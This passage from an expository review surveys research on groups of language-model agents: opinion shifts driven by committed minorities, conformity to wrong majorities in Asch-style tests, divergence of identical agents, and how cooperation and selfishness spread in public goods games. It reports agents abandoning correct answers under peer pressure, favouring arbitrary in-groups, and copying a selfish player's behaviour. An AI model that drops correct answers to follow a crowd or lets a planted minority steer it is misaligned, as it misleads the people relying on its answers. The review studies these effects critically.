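A temporary campaign can therefore have a permanent effect. The researchers added 35 committed agents, like those in the naming game, to a group of 50 Gemma agents and later removed them. On the gender question, the 50 kept their new opinion, but on energy, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect. For some pairs, committed agents equal to less than 10 per cent of a group's size were enough to change its opinion permanently.

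The paper calls a group "misaligned" whenever it is stuck on the opposite of what the same agents would choose from an even start. The word covers a group of cat-lovers stuck on dogs as well as a group that has adopted a harmful view. The prompt gave the agents only names and positions, with no reasons for either opinion, and the models with adjustable reasoning ran with it switched off or at its minimum. The experiment shows how much the number of supporters alone can influence agents, and agents that argue with one another may behave differently.

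### Friendly and unfriendly neighbours

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) had agents exchange reasons as well as votes. They ran 9,600 communities of 32 agents for eight rounds each, using four small models: GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each community discussed one question with two possible answers. Forty of the questions were competition mathematics problems, and twenty were political statements to accept or reject, such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy".

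The agents in a community ran on the same model but had different contexts. For mathematics, each agent saw the worked solution to a different problem. For politics, each had the profile of a different person, with an age, a political leaning and some character traits. In every round, each agent sent its neighbours its answer and one supporting reason. The software sorted the messages each agent received into two inboxes, one for friendly connections and one for unfriendly ones. The agent then answered again, seeing only the latest messages.

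El and colleagues describe the outcome in terms of social pressure. An agent is under pressure when it disagrees with friendly neighbours, agrees with unfriendly ones or goes against its own leaning, and it tends to move to the answer with less pressure. Let s_j be +1 or −1 for the answer of neighbour j. Let J_ij be +1 if agents i and j are friendly, −1 if they are unfriendly and 0 if they don't communicate, and let g_i be agent i's own leaning. The chance that agent i answers +1 is then

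P = σ(β Σ J_ij s_j + g_i), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This is the same S-shaped curve as before, since ½[tanh(x) + 1] equals σ(2x). The formula for the two letters is the special case in which every agent is friendly with every other agent and no agent has a leaning.

With a single β, the equation sometimes predicted little better than chance. It worked much better once friendly and unfriendly neighbours had separate weights, for a reason that is clear from the fitted values:

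| Model | Friendly, politics | Unfriendly, politics | Friendly, maths | Unfriendly, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.00 | −0.47 | 3.03 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.76 | −0.01 | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 0.32 | 1.94 | 0.36 |

A negative weight means that agents move away from a neighbour's answer. Only GPT-4o mini clearly did this, and only on politics. In most other cases, an unfriendly neighbour was still persuasive, but less than a friendly one. This explains why more and more communities moved towards consensus as the rounds went on, since two lasting camps would need members who repel each other about as strongly as friends attract. Communities didn't always settle on the side that led at the start. With GPT-4o mini and Qwen, the initial majority dissolved or lost its lead in up to 11 or 12 per cent of communities.

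### How well the pressure model predicts

Most agents keep their answer from one round to the next, so a rule that always predicts "no change" is right most of the time, even though it never predicts a switch. El and colleagues therefore scored predictions separately for agents that switched and agents that didn't, and for each of the two answers, then averaged the scores. On this measure, "no change" scores exactly 50 per cent for the next round.

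On questions it had not been fitted to, the pressure model scored 75 to 86 per cent when predicting the next round and 61 to 77 per cent when predicting all eight rounds from only the starting answers. Its scores changed little on new random networks. The researchers also tested GPT-4o mini on networks with different shapes, such as square grids. On these, the pressure model scored 85 to 98 per cent for the next round and 60 to 89 per cent when predicting from the starting answers.

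These results are good for an equation that ignores the content of the messages, although predictions from the start are much weaker than predictions one round ahead. Part of this weakness arises because a community often took a different course when the researchers reran it with the same agents, question and network. The equation was better at predicting the mix of outcomes over many communities. Its predicted shares of outcomes such as "kept its majority" or "remained split" were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics.

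A smaller test used current models, with 32 agents on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 on DeepSeek V4 Flash in the same community. The refitted equation scored 80 to 82 per cent when predicting the next round and 67 to 70 per cent when predicting from the start, about as well as it did for the small models.

### Better mathematics, and a drift to the right

Discussion improved the communities' answers to the mathematics problems. With all four models, more majorities changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. To look for the cause, El and colleagues gave separate weights to neighbours with the right answer and neighbours with the wrong one. In every model, friendly neighbours who were right influenced agents more than friendly neighbours who were wrong. The total weights were 3.22 for right and 2.91 for wrong with GPT-4o mini, and 2.04 and 1.78 with Qwen. Unfriendly neighbours who were wrong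 also pushed agents away more strongly than unfriendly neighbours who were right.

These weights describe the improvement but leave its cause uncertain. One plausible cause is that correct answers usually come with better reasons, which the receiving agent can check. Another is that agents sometimes correct themselves when they reconsider the problem, whatever their neighbours wrote. The equation estimates each agent's leaning only from its profile and the text of the question, so these independent corrections could look like the influence of correct neighbours. Sending agents the same votes without the reasons would help separate the two causes.

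On the political statements, majorities moved from left to right more often than from right to left, and three of the four models showed this drift. El and colleagues see this as a sign that discussion can amplify a bias of the underlying model. The drift is a little surprising, since Gemma's groups in the experiments with opinion pairs started from an even split and moved to gender self-identification and renewable energy. But the two designs differ in many ways, and agents with assigned political profiles may not lean the same way as the model without a profile. There were also only twenty statements, so their wording matters. If discussion tends to make agents more willing to accept a statement, and more of the statements express right-wing views, the result would look like a drift to the right.

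### Majorities that are wrong

The classic test of conformity in people is Solomon Asch's experiment from 1951. A volunteer had to say which of three lines was as long as a reference line, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), people who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's were wrong less than 0.7 per cent of the time. The error rate was 2.8 per cent with one actor, 12.8 per cent with two and 33.3 per cent with three. Adding more actors made little difference.

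In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) gave similar tasks to image-reading models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ovis and Mistral families. When the models answered alone, they almost always matched lines, matched colours and compared numbers of dots correctly. The researchers then added up to ten wrong answers from other "participants" to the prompt. Every model made more errors, and some gave the wrong answer nearly every time. Error rates for a few of the larger models levelled off after three or four wrong answers, as they do for people, but most models kept getting worse as the list grew. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reported both these results and the experiment with two letters on the psychology news site PsyPost.

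Each model in Bellina and colleagues' experiments had to reply with a single letter, which left it no room to look at the picture again or to reason. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) used text questions to measure how often 23 open models abandoned a correct answer. Each model first answered alone, then received the questions it had got right a second time, with answers from invented peers. The error rate without peers is therefore zero by design. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge), GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science) and SimpleQA (short factual questions with no options).

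| What the peers say | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gives a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most are wrong, one is right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four give the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The same, with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |
| The same, with great certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |

The percentages are the share of correct answers that models changed to the peers' wrong answer. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. To reduce this problem, Hussain and Nielbo did a second count using only answers that a model had kept when a single peer disagreed. Models still changed 14.7 per cent of these answers on MMLU and 34.4 per cent on GPQA when faced with four wrong peers.

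Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found less conformity. They tested 12 open models on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's line-comparison task, with seven peers giving the wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3 per cent of the time, or 6.7 per cent when told to reason step by step.

### Evidence or herding

Giving in to a wrong majority is a mistake only in hindsight, because an agent usually can't tell whether its peers are right, and several independent opinions are good evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and each agent is independently right 60 per cent of the time. One agent thinks the answer is A, and three others say B. Each opinion multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds in favour of B are therefore 1.5³/1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69 per cent, so the agent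 should switch to B.

If the agent is right 99 per cent of the time on questions like this, the odds that its answer is correct are 99 to 1. Three opposing peers who are each right 60 per cent of the time reduce these odds only to about 29 to 1, so the agent should keep its answer. If two of the three peers copied the third, they count as a single opinion, which balances the agent's own when all are equally reliable. Herding occurs when agents treat every repetition of an answer as new evidence. Copies of one model are especially prone to herding, because they may all make the same mistake without having read one another's answers.

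In some of the results, models seem to weigh evidence sensibly. Among the 23 models in Hussain and Nielbo's study, those that knew more conformed less on the multiple-choice questions. The pattern was far stronger across the 57 subjects of MMLU, with a correlation of −0.92 between the models' accuracy in a subject and their conformity in it. Models conformed most on SimpleQA, where they can't work out an answer and have only their memory to rely on when four peers disagree. Peers were slightly more persuasive when they gave a reason and less persuasive when they expressed certainty.

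Other results are hard to defend in this way. Bellina and colleagues' models could see the correct colour and still gave the wrong one. Soffer and colleagues told models that they belonged to "Group Blue" and that the other participants belonged to Group Blue or Group Green, with no further explanation. Models followed a wrong majority 16.4 per cent of the time when it was from Group Blue and 4.2 per cent when it was from Group Green, although group membership gave no information about who was right. People showed a stronger bias in a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues cite, conforming 58 per cent of the time with their own group and 8 per cent with the other group.

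A model that never gives way also never learns from its peers, so teaching models to resist doesn't solve the problem. Hussain and Nielbo therefore ran a second test, in which all the peers gave the right answer to questions that a model had got wrong. They tried five ways of prompting models to answer immediately but with less deference, such as telling them to reflect before accepting the group's view. Every prompt that made models significantly better at keeping right answers also made them worse at accepting corrections. The strongest published method saved 7.9 per cent more of the right answers on MMLU but lost 15.3 per cent of the corrections.

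Step-by-step reasoning was the only method that improved both resistance and openness to correction. On MMLU subjects where models can derive the answer, it increased resistance by 7.2 points and openness by 9.6. Reasoning gives the model some evidence of its own to compare with the peers' answers. On GPQA and SimpleQA, where the models' reasoning was less reliable, it reduced one kind of error but increased the other, as the other methods did.

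### The prompt, the display and the model

The prompts in all these experiments may implicitly tell the model to conform. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tried five wordings, some of which replaced "friends" with "people" or described joining a group on a social network. The more advanced models barely changed their behavior, though the weaker ones varied somewhat. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested the prompt's influence more directly, in conversations where dissenting agents had a private belief and an instruction to fit in. Removing that instruction cut conformity by about 14 percentage points on average across eight models, and removing a statement that the others seemed supportive cut it by 3.2 points. Some conformity remained without either, so the prompt can strengthen the effect considerably but isn't the only cause.

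How the votes appear matters at least as much. In Bellina and colleagues' colour task, Qwen2.5 32B conformed much less when a fifth of the listed answers were correct, and hardly at all when half of them were. Describing the participants as scientists or judges increased conformity, and describing them as children or chatbots reduced it. Most models also conformed more when the researchers told them their answers were public. The effect of a single dissenter is less clear. One correct peer reduced conformity in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, as it does with people, but in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, a correct peer with the same group label as the majority made no difference.

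An agent also reacts to the majority it sees, which may not be the real one. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues point out that a minority could look like a majority if it posts more often or if a platform's ranking favours its posts.

Whether more capable models conform more probably depends on the task. More capable models followed the majority more closely in the choice between two letters, but in Hussain and Nielbo's tests the more accurate models conformed less. A capable model is more likely to know the right answer when there is one, but when neither option is better, the votes are the only useful information, and a capable model uses them consistently. Size alone did not predict conformity on MMLU in Hussain and Nielbo's sample, where the correlation between active parameters and conformity was 0.01. Bellina and colleagues found that larger models conformed less on easy pictures but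 remained vulnerable to the majority's influence on pictures near the limit of what they could judge.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model 100 times to fill the gap in a sentence, to see which words it would write unprompted. They then offered it two of these words and two unsuitable ones, and told it that up to ten other participants had all chosen the one it picked less often. One participant raised that word's share by an average of 22 percentage points and ten raised it by 49, but the share changed little beyond five participants. With ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

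When the participants chose a word that the model had never written, that word gained 30 points if it was close in meaning to the model's favourite and nothing if it changed the sense of the sentence. Several words can fit such a gap, so a model that switches between them isn't making an error. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could still lead a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps. They have not tested this, because all their trials were single questions in new conversations.

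## How identical agents come to differ

So far, influence between agents has mostly made them more alike. Copies of one model can also come to differ. Adaptation alone would not cause this, because two agents that each move toward the other end up more alike than they began. For copies to diverge, something has to magnify the small differences between them.

The first differences come from the random sampling of tokens, and memory can magnify them. If an agent happens to discuss mortality with agent 5, the conversation enters the first agent's context, which may make it more likely to invite agent 5 again and return to the subject.

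Pólya's urn, a classic model, shows how large these differences can become. An agent repeatedly chooses between partners A and B. Its chance of choosing each is proportional to the number of past talks with that partner, plus one. The first choice is a coin toss, but after one talk with A the odds are 2 to 1 in A's favour. After 30 talks, every split from 30–0 to 0–30 is equally likely, so there is a 71 per cent chance that one partner has had at least 20 of them. If the agent tossed a coin for every choice, that chance would be about 10 per cent. Identical agents that follow the urn rule end up with different favourites, although none started with a preference.

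### The cocktail party

In a demonstration by Lai and colleagues, ten copies of Claude 2.1, named L1 to L10, attended a simulated cocktail party. In each of the 30 rounds, an agent could invite only one other agent to a private conversation but could accept any number of invitations. The conversations could be about anything and lasted until one agent chose to leave.

Over time, the agents spread their conversations across fewer partners. In each stretch of ten rounds, the ratio measured was the number of different partners an agent had talked to, divided by its number of conversations. This ratio fell by 0.006 per round (p < 0.001), and the equivalent ratio for invitations fell by 0.010 per round (p = 0.002). From the first ten rounds to the last ten, the total declines were about 0.12 and 0.2.

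The researchers also turned each pair's conversations into embedding vectors and measured their distance from the average of all conversations in the same ten rounds. Pairs that talked more than five times during the party ("tight" pairs) moved away from the average by 0.002 per round (p = 0.017), while the other, "loose" pairs moved towards it by 0.001 per round (p = 0.004). Lai and colleagues conclude that close pairs developed interests of their own, and they compare the narrowing circles to homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. But these agents started out identical, so at first no partner was more similar to them than another. A habit of returning to familiar partners, as in the urn, would explain the narrowing just as well.

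The distance measure also can't show whether the tight pairs grew apart from one another. If they all moved in the same direction, away from many loose pairs, their distance from the average would still rise. The only party conversation printed in the paper suggests this is possible. L3 and L5 call each other "esteemed" and "wise", talk about souls and eternal mystery, and part with bows. This closely resembles the "spiritual bliss" pattern Anthropic reported about a year later, so several tight pairs may have been moving toward the same attractor.

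The p-values probably make the trends look more certain than they are. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten rounds, and only three non-overlapping windows fit in the whole party. A regression that treats every window as independent therefore counts much of the evidence many times. The figures also come from a single party, and the researchers acknowledge that the network could look different by chance.

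A repeat with Claude 3 Opus supported only part of the result. Its conversations were longer and filled the context after about ten rounds, so the software dropped the oldest conversations. The agents' circles narrowed again, though they kept more partners than the Claude 2.1 agents had. Tight pairs again moved away from the average by 0.002 per round. Loose pairs, which had moved toward the average in the Claude 2.1 run, now moved away from it by 0.001 per round. Lai and colleagues still call the results consistent with that run.

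A version with Gemini Pro produced sentences that mixed languages, such as "the future of language models is both exciting and 充滿希望" (full of hope). The researchers compare these sentences to pidgins and creoles, but an occasional switch into Chinese is far from a language that a whole community shares. They don't report how many such sentences appeared, and they concede that training on several languages may explain them.

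### Sentences by single agents and pairs

Lai and colleagues then tested whether the party had made the agents more creative. The agents had to write sentences of no more than 40 words, each containing seven given words, such as "moonlight", "ocean" and "enigma". The researchers used five sets of words and compared three conditions. In the first, a single agent answered repeatedly. In the second, agents from the party chose partners, brainstormed with them and then wrote their sentences. In the third, the researchers paired agents that had talked to each other least.

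The diversity score is the variance of the valid sentences' embeddings. To be valid, a sentence had to be coherent, include all seven words, keep to the limit and not repeat another sentence.

| Condition | Diversity | p, compared with single agent | Share of valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.078 | – | 0.823 |
| Self-chosen pairs | 0.091 | 0.254 | 0.947 |
| Distant pairs | 0.110 | 0.001 | 0.932 |

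Only the distant pairs were clearly more diverse than the single agent. The paper doesn't test the difference between distant and self-chosen pairs, the comparison that would show whether distance matters.

It is also unclear whether pairing or history caused the gain. The paired agents had both memories of a party and a partner to brainstorm with, while the single agent had neither. Testing new agents in pairs and agents from the party alone would separate these explanations. The distant pairing was also uneven, since L1 or L5 took part in six of the eight pairs and L1 brainstormed with four partners before it answered. Pairing alone could explain the higher share of valid answers, since a partner can point out a missing word.

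With Claude 3 Opus, the group again beat the single agent on both measures, but distant pairs were no more diverse than self-chosen ones. The researchers suggest that almost every agent had already talked to every other, so no pair was really distant.

Lai and colleagues go much further, claiming that such groups can generate "functional diversity beyond the limits of human variety". No people took part in the experiments, so the results can't support this. The sentences also weren't very diverse in absolute terms. For embedding vectors of length 1, such as OpenAI's, a total variance of v corresponds to an average similarity of 1 − v. The average similarity was therefore about 0.92 for the single agent and 0.89 for the distant pairs, where 1 means identical. Seven compulsory words would make human sentences similar too, so a fair comparison would need people doing the same task.

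A later paper, *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), gives some reason for doubt, though it studied a different kind of diversity. In its resource-extraction game, 92 per cent of Claude agents, 95 per cent of Nova agents and all the Llama agents fell into the same cooperative type. Human populations usually include several types, among them free riders, though the human figures came from a different game.

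### Separate memories

*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) placed ten copies of Llama 2 7B at random on a 50-by-50 grid. At the start, the agents differed only in their identifying numbers and positions. In each of 100 steps, an agent sent a message to any agents within five squares, rewrote a summary that served as its memory, and then moved or stayed put.

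Agents that met formed clusters. Messages became more alike within each cluster and more different between clusters, but the agents' memories remained distinct. Although the grid was empty, one cluster began to discuss a cave and a hill, and another looked for treasure among imaginary trees. Hashtags also spread within clusters, and an agent that joined late adopted the ones already in use.

Takata and colleagues also gave the agents the Myers-Briggs test, a popular but disputed questionnaire that sorts people into 16 personality types. Nine of the ten agents had the same type at the start, but by the end the group had five types. The agents probably changed less than this makes it seem, because they started near the middle of three of the test's four scales, where a few different answers are enough to change the type.

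In a control experiment with ten trials for each message range, agents that could exchange messages developed more types than agents that couldn't. However, the most common final type was the same at every range, including zero, and none of the ten agents in the main run had started with it. Some of the change therefore came from agents moving about and rewriting their memories over 100 steps, without any influence from other agents.

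Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Is this machine playing?* that identical agents can come to differ without partners. They left thirteen copies of Claude Opus 4.7 each alone on an identical simulated island for 30 hours, with instructions to be curious but no task. The island and the agent's context reset every hour, and only the agent's own files carried over. Twelve agents recorded a climbing technique that combined jumping with moving. The thirteenth never recorded it, never reached a raised platform and spent most of its time arranging blocks into pictures, such as a butterfly and a sailboat.

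The best evidence that memory itself changes behaviour comes from an experiment that transferred it between agents. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) built a world of 50 agents on Qwen3.5, each with its own written persona. They then created an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and gave its memories to twenty other agents, which kept their own personas. On personality measures, these agents moved about 60 per cent of the way towards the authoritarian agent. Giving them the authoritarian persona instead of the memories had a slightly smaller effect. All the memories came from one extreme agent, so ordinary memories may have less influence.

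Alisch and colleagues also ran their world ten times from the same start, which tests whether the narrowing of contact that Lai and colleagues saw at a single party recurs. In all ten runs, contact was broad at first and then narrowed to a small number of lasting pairs. The longer two agents had been in continuous contact, the more likely they were to stay in contact for another hour, until that chance levelled off at about 90 per cent after seven hours.

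This looks like the urn, but sorting could produce the same curve. If some pairs suit each other and others don't, the unsuitable ones split up early and leave those that would have lasted anyway. The repeated runs suggest some sorting, because certain pairs formed in more of the runs than expected by chance, whereas in a pure urn the favoured pairs would differ from run to run.

Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first two hours of contact were about 1.24 times as likely as average to form a lasting tie. Similar personalities did not predict lasting ties. However, the same pairs formed repeatedly only with the original model and personas. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-4.5-Air kept more lasting partners.

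### Similar answers from different models

Models with no separate histories can give very similar answers, even when they come from different companies. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. In 79 per cent of model-question pairs, the average similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, and two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page.

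In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and found the effect smaller than it looks. Jiang and colleagues had given the similarity of unrelated answers, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. But two answers to the same question share a topic and a style even when their ideas differ, as when one calls time a river and the other calls it a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32 per cent of them exceed 0.8. Pairs of the original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

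Neither team compared the models with people, and "time is a river" is an old human metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small number of answers from online workers but didn't use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They found that prompts asking for originality made the models' answers more varied. With the strongest prompts, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, so much of the added variety may be in wording.

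These results are compatible with the agents' divergence. Jiang and colleagues put each question to a model with no history. The other experiments show that agents can diverge as they accumulate histories, though they start from a narrow range.

### What keeps a group varied

Differences between agents are useful in practice. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a "symmetry trap", in which identical agents that act at the same time without communicating fail to divide targets among themselves. Repeated interaction may help agents avoid this. According to *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026), Takata and colleagues later found that agents developed different roles in the El Farol problem, where each agent wants to visit a bar only if it isn't crowded.

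Using different models is one way to get variety, even though they tend to answer open-ended questions similarly. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) had groups of agents discuss a project, usually a food delivery app, and used two other models to record behaviour such as leading, agreeing and making small talk. The similarity of the agents' behaviour profiles, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.56 in groups of different models and 0.85 among eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B. In the mixed groups, it rose to 0.77 when agents saw one another's real model names and to 0.89 when they had no instructions.

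The copies in that experiment all read the same conversation, which gave them little chance to build separate histories. Shared conversation may keep agents similar even over months. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) followed six agents for about twelve weeks. The writing they did on their own initiative became easier to tell apart, but their messages in a shared chat stayed almost indistinguishable. The agents ran on models from four families and the researchers kept changing the software, so separate histories may not explain why the agents' independent writing diverged. The similarity in the chat is more striking because the models differed.

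Limited contact allowed local customs to form in Takata and colleagues' experiment. When messages reached every agent, the agents created hardly any new hashtags. As a group they discussed more topics, but they wrote about each one in more similar ways.

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) mainly studied how the organisation of a discussion affects the variety of ideas it produces. They had groups of agents, mostly running on DeepSeek-V3, write more than 10,000 research proposals, and estimated how many effectively different ideas each set contained. Leaderless groups of agents playing junior researchers scored 8.08, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. The experts' proposals were somewhat better, at 8.50 out of 10 for quality against 7.88. When all the agents in a group had equal standing, senior agents produced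 more varied proposals than junior ones, so seniority alone did not reduce variety.

Chen and colleagues found that discussions started with more varied ideas when agents wrote down their own before reading anyone else's. Splitting the group into subgroups sustained more criticism in the later rounds. Adding agents barely increased total diversity. The diversity score per agent fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Writing ideas first and using subgroups also helped with GPT-5.1, but its ideas stayed within a narrow range however the researchers organised the group.

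## How cooperation and cheating spread

The ten agents at Lai and colleagues' cocktail party left with different histories. After a further test, the researchers concluded that a group that has spent time together resists selfish behaviour better than agents that have not. Two years later, a far larger set of experiments on cheating showed that one bad example can change how most of a team behaves. Both findings depend on what the agents had in their contexts when they saw the bad example, which could explain why the findings seem to conflict.

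### A game about a common pot

Lai and colleagues used a public goods game for two players. Each agent gets $100 and decides how much to put into a pot. The software multiplies the pot by 1.3 and splits it equally. An agent that gives c while its partner gives d therefore ends with

100 − c + 0.65(c + d) = 100 − 0.35c + 0.65d.

Each dollar given costs the giver 35 cents and earns the partner 65.

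| | Partner gives $100 | Partner gives $0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives $100 | $130 | $65 |
| Agent gives $0 | $165 | $100 |

Two generous agents earn more than two selfish ones, but in a single game an agent earns more by giving nothing, whatever its partner does.

Agents running on Claude 2.1 with no history gave $72.50 on average. Two agents that had been at the party and often talked to each other gave $87.80, and two that had been there but never talked to each other gave $97. Trust in a particular partner can't explain the larger amounts, since the pair that had never talked gave more. Something about having been at the party seems to have increased giving.

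For the second test, Lai and colleagues added a selfish player that always gave nothing. It played against one ordinary agent, which then played against a second, which then played against a third. They ran each chain 20 times and compared what the first and second agents gave before and after their bad experience. They later repeated the test with Claude 3 Opus.

| Agents | First agent, before → after | Second agent, before → after |
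|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, no history | $72.50 → $34.00 | $80.00 → $27.00 |
| Claude 2.1, party group A | $100.00 → $79.75 | No effect |
| Claude 2.1, party group B | $100.00 → $86.75 | No effect |
| Claude 3 Opus, no history | $65.75 → $39.75 | $82.85 → $55.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus, party group | $66.25 → $41.00 | $75.00 → $64.50 |

Among agents without a history, selfishness passed down the chain without weakening. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro agents without a history also gave significantly less at both steps. Among the Claude 2.1 party agents, the first gave somewhat less and the second gave as much as before.

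The evidence for this protection is weaker than it looks. L1 came first in both party groups, so the first-step results all come from one agent's history, sampled many times. The second agents also had an easier test than the agents without a history, because their partners gave about $80 or $87 rather than about $34. To test whether the second agent had any resistance of its own, the researchers would have needed to pair it with a partner that gave as little.

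With Claude 3 Opus, the first agent's protection disappeared. Its contribution fell by $25.25 inside the group and $26 outside. The second agent's contribution fell by $10.50 inside and $27.35 outside, so that agent still had some protection.

### Friendly history and repeated exploitation

The party agents had many pages of warm conversation in their contexts, much of it about human dignity and shared values. This alone might explain their generosity. The game's instructions gave the agents no goal, so they could have adopted the common good as their goal from those conversations.

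In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and let them put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, a disaster might destroy whatever the agents had kept. Four of the five models gave about their usual amount even when there was no chance of disaster and therefore no benefit to giving. Telling each agent that only its own final payoff mattered cut Claude Haiku 4.5's zero-risk contribution from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4. Much of what looks like cooperation between copies of a model may therefore be default behavior that one added sentence can remove.

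Lai and colleagues could separate the effect of friendly text from that of group membership by giving new agents either a transcript of a party they had not attended or an equally long neutral conversation. If the friendly transcript worked as well as a real history, the protection would come from the text, and a developer could supply that text without running a party.

It is also unclear how long the protection would last, because each agent in the chain had only one bad game. Huynh and colleagues placed single agents beside five partners that never gave anything. Once the pool could no longer reach its target, after about six rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna gave almost nothing more. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 gave another 12.1 and 11.1 units, out of a possible 16 or so. Some models thus stop cooperating when it is hopeless, while others keep giving, which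 rewards the exploiter. Neither pattern is quite what one would want from a group meant to resist exploitation.

The selfish player in Lai and colleagues' chain was also an outsider. They expect betrayal by a trusted member to do more harm, but did not test this. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) comes closer to testing it. In that study, eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups allocated points over ten rounds. When a group turned on one of its own members, a signal of the group's own norm repaired the relationship, but an apology from the members responsible did not.

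### Cooperation over generations

Agents can also pass on ways of cooperating to their successors. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, the software pairs the agents, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives double that amount. No two agents meet twice, so the recipient can never give anything back to the donor.

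Generosity can still benefit the giver if others find out about it. The donor sees what share of the recipient's resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, what share the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on up to three steps back. Agents can then favour those who have been generous to others, which researchers call indirect reciprocity. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), which studies public gossip as a way to spread reputations, argues that self-interested agents will cooperate in such a game only if they build a system of indirect reciprocity.

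After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote modified versions and joined them for the next generation. Over ten generations, average resources rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly with GPT-4o. One early Claude strategy started by giving 40 per cent, while one from the tenth generation started with 62 per cent and had detailed rules for giving less to stingy recipients.

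Claude agents failed to sustain cooperation in two of their five runs. In the first generation, agents gave 44 and 47 per cent on average in those two runs, and 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation collapses if it starts below some threshold. That is plausible, but even if the starting level had no effect, the two failed runs would have the two lowest averages one time in ten.

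The cause of the rise is also uncertain. Generous strategies might have spread because they did well, or Claude might make strategies a little more generous whenever it rewrites them. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents less so. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in a different setting by adding a condition without selection, where only rewriting can produce a trend.

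Selection alone often works against cooperation. When group members contribute to a shared pool, the one that gives least always ends up with the most, so selecting the richest individuals favours free riders. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Celiktemel, Vallinder, Hughes and others in which cooperation collapsed when prompts were selected for individual success but persisted when selection was between whole groups.

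Group size matters for a similar reason. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies under either a "collective" or a "selfish" instruction. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users with higher payoffs.

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
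|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare here runs from 0 (the worst possible total payoff) to 100 per cent (the best). In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 returns 2/n to the contributor, where n is the size of the group. The return is 0.5 in a group of four but 0.03 in a group of 64, so contributors lose much more by giving in the larger group. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, whose high earnings lead other users to copy them.

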